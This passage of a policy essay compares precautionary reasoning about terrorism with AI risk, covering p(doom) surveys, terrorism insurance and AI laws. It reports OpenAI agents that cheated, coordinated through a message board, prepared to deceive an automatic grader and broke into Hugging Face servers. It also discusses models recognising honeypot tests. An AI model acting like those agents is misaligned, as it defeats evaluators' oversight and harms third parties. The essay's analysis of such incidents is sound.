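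If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were no more than 6 per cent of them. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its figure of 90 per cent describes agents that were already associating with others that were cheating. Nobody knows how many of the rest saw the board and did not use it.

A bigger difficulty is that a model may recognise the scene as a test. Agent-4 does so in the story, because its tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work. Suppose researchers start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is deceptive, that an honest model passes a honeypot 99 times in 100, and that a deceptive one sees through it and passes 80 times in 100. A pass lowers their suspicion only to about 8 per cent, but a failure raises it to about 69 per cent. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence of deception than a pass is of honesty. A failure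 can mislead too, if the model takes the scene for fiction and plays along. The break-in can't be discounted for that reason, because the agents attacked the real servers of a real company, Hugging Face.

### "Frontier Panic"

In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026) thinks that stories about dangerous models have created a new object of fear, "governable only through the specialized expertise of AI labs and safety organizations". Her essay appeared in *Palladium* magazine on 30 July, between the break-in and METR's report. She writes that "frontier model" once simply meant the most advanced system available. Around 2023 companies and governments began to use it for systems they considered dangerous enough to need special oversight. Since then, the public has repeatedly heard scenarios in which such models empty bank accounts, attack hospitals or blackmail executives.

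Wakefield finds the same pattern in climate politics, where scientists defined a "safe operating space for humanity" and experts took charge of its boundaries. In both cases, an authority announces a catastrophe and secures its own position by holding it back. Much of this resembles Aradau and van Munster's argument, but they were concerned about suspects, whereas Wakefield wants people to be free to experiment with powerful models by taking them apart and rebuilding them. She expects guardrails to stifle new kinds of art and technology before anyone knows what they could be.

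Her essay opens with the Hugging Face break-in as an example of news that sets off a panic. It is a poor example for her purposes, because the break-in really happened and the victim was a company that exists to help people share models, which is the kind of open technical culture she wants to protect. She compares the fear of AI to a scientist's warning not to stand at the edge of Victoria Falls, and answers that people travel from all over the world to stand there. But those visitors can see where the edge is, and one person's fall does not kill the rest of humanity.

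Wakefield is right that the labs hold most of the knowledge. METR's investigators worked by agreement with OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had closed off access to it. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions. A commenter on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that examines plane crashes. This would address Wakefield's complaint about who governs by giving outsiders more power over the labs rather than by removing the guardrails.

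### Looking ahead without prophecy

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a more modest approach to the future, called anticipatory ethics. Its practitioners try to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. Lazar thinks this is worth doing when progress is fast, inventions reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence the outcome. He believes that AI meets all these conditions. He dismisses the complaint that studying future harms takes attention away from present ones as an empirical claim that its supporters have not established.

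But he also criticises much of the theory of AI extinction as deterministic, because some of its supporters think they can predict the end of human life from the nature of superintelligence, without knowing anything about the world in which it arrives. This criticism fits Yudkowsky and Soares's title rather well, but applies less to *AI 2027*, where the outcome depends on a race with China and on what a committee decides in October.

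Lazar suggests that ethicists work within a "technological horizon", the futures people can reasonably understand from today's systems and institutions. Within it, they should ask which features of a system would make particular harms more likely where people will use it, rather than predict how everything will turn out. The events of July suit this approach. OpenAI gave its agents a shared software store, tasks that many of them could not complete, and budgets that let some run for days. One of its researchers also told METR that it had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. Engineers can change each of these things without first settling whether AI will kill everyone.

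His example of success is discrimination by automated decision systems, where the harm so far has been smaller than the academic literature led people to fear. He credits the researchers who gave early warning. That may be true, but a forecaster could give the same explanation for any predicted disaster that didn't happen.

Lazar suspects that even AI that transforms every part of society lies within the horizon, because the companies now in the lead will probably build it from systems like today's. His method is least useful for the machine Soares describes, which is smarter than everyone and may depend on a technique nobody has invented yet. Kokotajlo and his co-writers faced the same difficulty when their story reached October 2027, and compared it to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. A spectator who cannot predict the moves can still predict the winner. But this works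 only because chess players are opponents, and the evidence that AI would oppose humans is much weaker than the evidence that it would be highly capable.

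## Does calculation disappear? Terrorism insurance and probability estimates for AI extinction

Terrorism insurance is a good test of whether precaution replaces calculation (the strong reading) or is only added to it (the weak reading). Aradau and van Munster chose the example themselves, and an insurer has to set a price whatever it believes about the limits of knowledge.

### A temporary law

Before September 2001, ordinary commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). After the attacks, nearly all of that cover disappeared. Reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, had borne most of the losses. An official of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified that insurers and reinsurers had both decided terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time".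 This seemed to support Beck's view that such dangers were beyond insurance.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the Treasury share the claims from a large attack. Under current rules, the Treasury shares claims only if its Secretary has certified the attack as terrorism and insured losses have passed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to a fifth of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and then a fifth of its losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in claims would pay $200 million and then $160 million, and the Treasury would pay the remaining $640 million. If total losses in a year pass $100 billion, neither the insurers nor the Treasury have to pay the excess, and Congress would decide what to do about it.

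Congress wrote the law to avoid both halves of the double infinity. The $100 billion ceiling limits the harm, at least for the purposes of the contract. The Treasury charges no premium in advance and would recover some of its money later through a surcharge on policyholders, so the government doesn't need to know the odds of an attack. Insurers could go back to calculating because the state had taken over the part of the risk that nobody could calculate, which left each insurer to estimate only the share of losses it keeps.

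Aradau and van Munster used the Act against Beck in 2007, stressing that Congress meant it as a stopgap until private firms had built a market. Congress renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now expires at the end of 2027. On 28 September 2026 the Senate voted by unanimous consent to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), which would make it last 32 years. The House had passed a different version in June, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text. Newsroom America listed a House vote on terrorism insurance for the second week of December.

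The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the programme has never paid a claim. It still matters to builders, because lenders often won't finance a large project without terrorism cover. A trade association of insurers told Hemenway much the same. Beck was closer to the truth about the permanence of the state's role than Aradau and van Munster allowed, but they were right that private firms would keep selling and pricing the cover.

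### Bonds and models

Insurers also began passing risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. These bonds pay a high rate of interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In 2019 Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, sold £75 million of such bonds covering terrorism alone.

Aradau and van Munster overdraw the contrast when they say that risks passed to the capital markets are no longer a matter of frequency and severity but of "capital market speculations". Suppose a $100 million bond pays 6 per cent a year more than a safe investment, but investors lose the whole sum if a terrorist attack happens. An investor who thinks the attack has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year expects to gain $6 million and lose $2 million. One who puts the chance at 7 per cent expects to lose money and won't buy. A speculator needs a view about frequency as much as an actuary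 does, though the speculator may have worse grounds for it.

They make a better point about what counts as a catastrophe. They quote the sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, who found that an insurer will take on a risk, however uncertain the science, if it can keep an acceptable ratio of claims to premiums. Each company's definition of catastrophe therefore depends on its finances, and a truck bomb that would ruin a small insurer might only reduce a large one's profits for a quarter.

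Firms such as Risk Management Solutions sell insurers the estimates behind these prices. Their modellers can work out fairly reliably what a bomb of a given size would do to a given building, because that is an engineering problem. Estimating how often somebody will set one off is much harder, and for that they rely on expert judgement and on reasoning about which targets attackers would prefer. An insurer that used a different frequency would charge a different premium or cover fewer offices on the same street. This counts as calculation if the test is whether another estimate would have changed the decision, so terrorism insurance supports the weak reading. But the frequency, one of the main inputs, comes from expert judgement, as do estimates of AI extinction.

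### Asking people for p(doom)

People in AI call a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, starts with two computer scientists at opposite ends of the range, Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists others in between, including 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, and over 80 per cent for Dan Hendrycks. It warns that many of them give no date, and that "doom" can mean extinction, some other existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of power.

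The best-known systematic estimates are now mostly out of date. The first came from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1 and 12 per cent.

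Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters over the specialists on AI, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

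In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied. In one version of her question, she asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

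In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey against critics who suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. She looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 per cent. This answers the critics well, but if people who have hardly considered the question give the same figure as everyone else, 5 per cent may partly be what people say when they think something is unlikely and don't want to rule it out. Field's survey raises a similar doubt. He found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and he thinks this explains part of the disagreement.

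More discussion doesn't seem to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed worked through the question together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither group moved far towards the other.

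### What replaced the old figures

Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon. The more careful forecasters have moved away from asking for a single probability of doom. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's early results. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked separately about a future in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

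The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median expert estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. They are 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 in the slow future, and 5 and 10 per cent in the fast one. In the fast future, the median for a catastrophe of this size from any cause was 15 per cent by 2100. Such a catastrophe would be far short of extinction, which the AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought about a quarter as likely. If that ratio still held, the new figures would imply about 0.5 to 2.5 per cent for extinction by 2100, though this is a rough conversion because it applies one group's ratio to another group's estimates.

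Murphy and colleagues also found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all subjects, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So the panel is not simply split into confident optimists and confident pessimists.

Other recent figures are much higher, largely because of who answered. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25 per cent, the middle half ran from 14 to 50, and the full range was 5 to 95. The question doesn't mention AI, and it combines two outcomes that some respondents regarded very differently. One put extinction alone below 10 per cent. Another noted that a future run by machines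 that shared our values might not be bad. The organisers acknowledge that people who work on existential risk are likely to think the risk is large.

The audience at a Harvard event gave an even higher estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent before anyone spoke, on a question adapted from Grace's with "unimpeded" added in a parenthesis. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website open to anyone, gave a much lower estimate. In March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

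The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of people. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2023 survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent, while those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. Estimates within one group can vary nearly as much. A commenter on the summit survey calculated that in the 2022 tournament the answers on AI extinction, leaving out seven people who said exactly zero, ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th.

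Press reports can also change what an estimate means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10 per cent chance each of leading to catastrophe within five years on present trends. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported one-in-five odds that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough damage to "kill millions". But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. An expert thinking of a very expensive cyberattack could have given the same answer as one thinking of a plague.

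### Eighty-one papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are much more critical of all this in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles about AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They found 233 articles, removed 45 duplicates and read the remaining 188 abstracts. They kept 110 articles for closer study, then dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81. They wanted to know how the articles defined AI, how they handled time and probability, and what they assumed about the world in which AI would develop.

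Many of the articles treated AI as a competitor to humans and measured its progress by games and benchmarks. A sizable share expected machines to become conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how. Almost none discussed the chips, money, companies or politics that any such future would need. The reviewers name a few exceptions, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that theories of runaway machine intelligence ignore bottlenecks and physical limits.

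They found calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates "very widespread". They call these "technologies of distance", a phrase from the historian Theodore Porter, who studied how officials use numbers to win the trust of people who don't know them. A figure looks more precise and impartial than a careful description, so readers see the person who supplies it as an expert rather than an author. If somebody calculates that a measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage, the measure also starts to sound obligatory.

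This finding fits poorly with the strong reading. Aradau and van Munster's critics of precaution complain that officials have stopped calculating, whereas Bareis and colleagues complain that people who write about human extinction calculate far too much.

Their evidence has gaps. They searched only for work in English and left out the blogs, books and preprints where much of the thinking on AI risk appears. They also missed anything published after September 2024, including *AI 2027*, which discusses chips, budgets and politics at length. They don't say how many of the 81 papers contain a probability. They offer no evidence about readers, so the psychological effect they describe is a plausible guess. A figure that implies an action isn't suspicious for that reason alone, since the result of a vaccine trial also implies one.

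Their conclusion goes further than their method allows. They write that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible, yet they end by calling these futures "wishful worries" instead of plausible trajectories. Bad arguments in a literature are a reason to distrust its numbers, but not much evidence about the risk itself, which could be higher or lower than those arguments suggest.

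### When the number stops mattering

Bareis and colleagues mention the usual formula for risk, the size of the loss times its probability. Working through this formula shows when an estimate of extinction risk affects a decision.

A measure is worth its cost *C* if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is now the amount by which the measure would reduce the probability of the loss *L*. The break-even value of *p* is *C*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the measure breaks even with a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and if the loss is a million times the cost, with a reduction of 0.0001 percentage points.

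For extinction, the ratio of loss to cost is enormous even on cautious assumptions. If each of the eight billion people now alive is valued at $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use, the loss comes to $8,000 trillion. A $1 trillion measure that removed the whole risk would then break even if the probability of extinction were one in 8,000, or 0.0125 per cent. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38 per cent is about thirty times higher. They and the most frightened people in the field ought therefore to agree to pay for such a measure, and their disagreement about p(doom) would not affect the decision.

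Few measures would remove the whole risk, however, and the *p* in the formula is the part of the risk that a measure removes, not p(doom). Suppose the same measure removed one per cent of the danger. That would be 0.0038 percentage points for somebody who puts the danger at 0.38 per cent, which is below break-even, and 0.05 points for somebody who puts it at 5 per cent, which is four times break-even. Whether the measure breaks even therefore depends on the estimate of the danger and on an estimate of how well the measure works, which people publish much less often.

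Bareis and colleagues object to longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now, partly because it makes the stakes so large. If extinction would also prevent 80 trillion future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, the break-even probability falls to roughly one in 80 million. Once *L* has no limit, any *p* above zero is enough. Someone who calculates expected values and someone who looks only at the worst case will then always recommend the same thing, so an observer could not tell from their decisions which of them had calculated.

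The calculation changes if the measure can itself cause the disaster. A forced worldwide halt to AI might start a war between the great powers, or hand the lead to a developer who ignores the halt and is less careful. If the chance of the measure causing the disaster is *q*, the measure is worth taking only if (*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*. Suppose a measure would remove a danger of 0.38 per cent but has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing the same loss. Then *p* − *q* is negative, so the measure is a mistake, and a bigger *L* makes it a worse one. Somebody who thought the measure would remove a 5 per cent danger should still take it.

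If the unlimited loss is the same on both sides of the inequality, one can ignore its size and choose whichever course makes it less likely. The inequality can then guide a choice, which seemed impossible earlier. But the choice depends entirely on whether *p* is larger than *q*, and estimates of *p* alone differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

However, the rescue works only if the side effect is as bad as the thing prevented. A war that killed a hundred million people, or a police state that lasted fifty years, would be a limited loss, which counts for nothing compared with an unlimited one. Somebody who reasons this way can calculate correctly and still approve almost anything short of extinction. Critics of precaution have more reason to worry about this than about a lack of calculation.

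### Calculation, judgement or rhetoric

The best case for treating published estimates as real calculation comes from the recent ones. The forecasting panel's questions specify dates and numbers of deaths, and its answers change in a sensible direction when the assumptions change. Forecasters can also check their accuracy on nearer events, as the mathematics result showed. And if expert judgement about the frequency of truck bombs is good enough to price insurance for an office block, it seems unfair to dismiss expert judgement about AI just because it is judgement. But extinction forecasts can't get the same feedback. Somebody who misjudges the frequency of terrorism will find out within a decade or two, whereas nobody will be left to confirm a forecast of extinction by 2100 if it comes true. The more elaborate calculations have the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* builds its totals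 from four component probabilities, which it describes as "rough numerical guesses".

Grace makes a more modest claim for the figures in her survey, which she treats as rough estimates by people who know the field and grants are probably not reliable forecasts. But people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this was false. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess. The guesses of many informed people are often better than the guess of whoever is in charge. She would rather people responded with more analysis than acted on the exact numbers.

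This fits the evidence best. We can't use a method whose result can shift 750,000-fold with the wording to determine whether *p* is larger than *q*. But it can still show that a worry is common among people who understand the technology, which is a reason to investigate further.

Bareis and colleagues' reading is most convincing when campaigners collect the figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, cites Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent, Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, and the 38 per cent of respondents in Grace's survey who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. To avoid extinction, it calls for a halt to the race. Side by side, the three figures look like repeated measurements of one quantity, but they are answers to different questions. Amodei, for example, was talking about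 something going "really quite catastrophically wrong", which isn't the same as everybody dying. Low figures can mislead too. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent sounds like a dismissal, but with eight billion people at risk, it implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

The strong reading therefore fails as a description, because insurers went on pricing terrorism and people who fear extinction produce many probability estimates. The weak reading survives, with a qualification that follows from the arithmetic. When somebody treats the loss as unlimited and ignores what the measure itself might cause, the estimates have no effect on the decision, and the result is what the strong reading would lead one to expect.

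The heads of AI companies are a harder case. *The Economics of p(doom)* observes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 per cent and have kept building. This makes the figures look insincere, but they could be sincere if each man believes that rivals would continue without him, so that stopping would remove very little of the danger. His *p* would then be small even though his p(doom) is large. That belief is convenient for the head of an AI company, and outsiders can't judge it without an estimate of how much risk one company's withdrawal would remove.

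## AI laws, company rules and proposed bans tested against the four features of precaution

A rule that bound every AI company would take away the excuse that rivals would carry on anyway. Since 2024, legislators, campaigners and AI companies have proposed many such rules, ranging from bans to requirements to publish a document.

Aradau and van Munster's four features of precaution (zero risk, the worst-case scenario, a shifted burden of proof, and serious and irreversible damage) can be used to compare AI laws, company rules and proposed bans with the detentions and wars of the years after 2001. The comparison has to be based on the wording of each rule, because people who fear extinction often settle for rules that don't mention it.

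### From a ban to a published document

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers would do so "safely and controllably", and until the idea has strong public buy-in. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the statement's supporters ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

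Yudkowsky and Soares would stop the work much sooner. They suggest in their book that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 unless international inspectors can monitor the chips. Colleagues at their institute drafted a treaty along these lines that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One of those chips performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so it would take about 32 years to reach the limit.

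California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set its limit a hundred times higher, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm" and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

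A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The New York law is due to take effect in January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report an incident.

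Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act allowed the European Commission to fine companies that breach them. Most leading American developers, though not Meta, signed a code of practice that sets out the details.

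Donald Trump took a different approach in an executive order on 2 June 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), officials devise classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

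Companies also write rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties safeguards to what the company's tests show a model can do. For example, Anthropic must guard a model more closely once it could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards before each step up.

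| Rule | Zero risk | Worst case decides | Developer must prove safety | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unclear: "safely" has no definition | Largely | Yes, to scientists, with public consent too | Extinction is among the reasons given |
| Treaty backed by Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly | No: they think extinction the likely result | Goes further: the ban applies whatever the developer can show | Yes |
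| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No: "unreasonable risk" | Partly | Partly: must test and certify | Not required |
| SB 53 | No: "material risk" | Partly | No: must disclose | Not required |
| RAISE Act as signed | No | Partly | No: must disclose | Not required |
| EU AI Act and code | No: "acceptable" risk | Partly | Partly: must rebut a presumption | Not required |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Partly: hacking | Not on paper | Not required |
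| Anthropic's policy | No | Partly | Yes, but to itself | Not required |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Only for loss of control | Largely | Yes, to a judge not yet agreed | Yes |

The AI rules with the most precautionary features are still proposals, and those with the force of law have the fewest. Belmarsh and the Iraq war were government actions, not proposals, so on paper AI regulation has gone the opposite way from counter-terrorism. Several entries are arguable, however, and what the American government did in June 2026 doesn't match the text of the order.

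### A catastrophe worth a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers such harm when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

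The London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, would have met the threshold of more than 50 deaths. Insurers can pay for a billion dollars of damage, and the American terrorism insurance programme stops paying only at $100 billion. California's legislators therefore set the bar for catastrophe far below irreversible harm. They may still have feared something much worse, since the law covers any larger disaster, including extinction. A low bar also has a practical advantage, because a prosecutor can act after a disaster of that size but not after an extinction.

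The definition also covers only "material" risks, which rules out remote dangers. Legislators did not say how small a chance is too small, so it is unclear whether Cheney's one per cent would count. The definition is limited to single incidents, so the law would not cover the slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Legislators also excluded the lawful activity of the federal government, whose conduct in the war on terror was Aradau and van Munster's main concern.

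The reporting rule may not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents prepared to deceive an automatic grader, but they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this counts. The duty to report would have been clearer under SB 1047, which covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

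So a law written with catastrophe in mind may not cover the most informative near miss so far, because its drafters made serious harm a condition of the duty. This fault is the opposite of the one Aradau and van Munster found in counter-terrorism, where officials acted against people who had done nothing.

### Who has to persuade whom

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has persuaded a regulator that the medicine is safe and works. Neither California nor New York requires anything like this for AI. AI laws mainly shift the burden of producing evidence, which lawyers distinguish from the burden of persuading the judge.

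SB 1047 went furthest. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and a senior executive to sign a yearly statement that included an assessment of the risk that following the company's own safety plan would not be enough. But if a developer released a dangerous model, the state's attorney general would have had to sue and convince a court. For a violation that caused harm or imminently threatened it, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

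SB 53 requires less evidence and carries smaller penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

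A company must obey the framework it publishes, but it also writes the framework and can rewrite it, so the law can't stop it from promising less. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models.

Anthropic's policy is nevertheless the clearest practical example of a shifted burden of proof. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not shown that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but they had not clearly ruled it out either, as they had for earlier models. Anthropic added the stronger safeguards anyway and called the step precautionary. Uncertainty counted against the model, as Aradau and van Munster would expect. But Anthropic, unlike the prisoners at Belmarsh, judged its own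 case, and it sold the model with stronger safeguards rather than keeping it off the market.

The Statement on Superintelligence demands far more. Its signatories disagree about whether it is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Hardin's announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Either description could be right, depending on whether anyone could meet the statement's conditions.

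Scientific consensus is a harder standard to meet than a regulator's approval. A drug regulator can decide after hearing both sides, but a consensus requires most experts to agree, in this case about a machine that nobody has built. Experts on AI risk currently disagree by factors of thousands. Developers could start by testing weaker systems, as drug companies start with a few dozen volunteers, but the results may not apply to stronger systems if the danger comes from a machine being cleverer than its testers. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". If "safely" means that, the standard is zero risk, which people don't require of bridges or vaccines, and the prohibition would probably be permanent. Russell's "adequate" is a much easier standard to meet.

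The condition about public buy-in has no counterpart among the four features. It concerns consent, and people could refuse even a safe machine because they didn't want to live alongside it. With the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone except the 5 per cent who supported the current unregulated development, but people who want regulation can also want superintelligence.

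European law falls between these cases. A company whose model exceeds the computing limit can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission rejects the argument if it is too weak. The burden of proof is on the company, but if it fails to meet that burden, it faces extra duties rather than a ban. The code of practice is stricter because its signatories promise to decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, and to leave a safety margin for what their tests might have missed.

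### Evidence about models that do not exist yet

Bareis and colleagues present SB 1047 as proof that fear of extinction already shapes law. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, helped draft the bill. Bareis and colleagues quote a description of its purpose, found in a California Assembly committee analysis, as reducing the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill itself reads more like ordinary negligence law, using terms such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". Its drafters asked for precautions against a future model, but they defined the developer's duty by what a careful company would do, not by the worst outcome anyone could imagine.

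Newsom's reasons for the veto are also harder to classify than his critics and admirers tend to suggest. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepts that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, which is the core of any precautionary argument, but he also insists that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". These demands are compatible if evidence of the danger can be found before a catastrophe happens. He thought the bill relied on the wrong evidence, because it singled out models by the cost and computing power of their training, and a small specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one that answers customers' emails. He warned that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security".

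All these rules still rely on imagination, but at an earlier stage than the case for invading Iraq did. Somebody has to imagine a novice making a pathogen before anybody can write a test of whether a model would help the novice. The scenario determines what to test for, and the test result determines what happens to the model. A model that fails to help with a pathogen needs fewer safeguards, whereas in Blair's argument, the inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq counted for nothing.

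The tests are the weak point, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and a badly written test may miss a danger nobody thought of. A company that responds to every clean result by saying the model may be hiding something repeats the reasoning about Iraq, although with AI the suspicion is sometimes reasonable.

### The voluntary order

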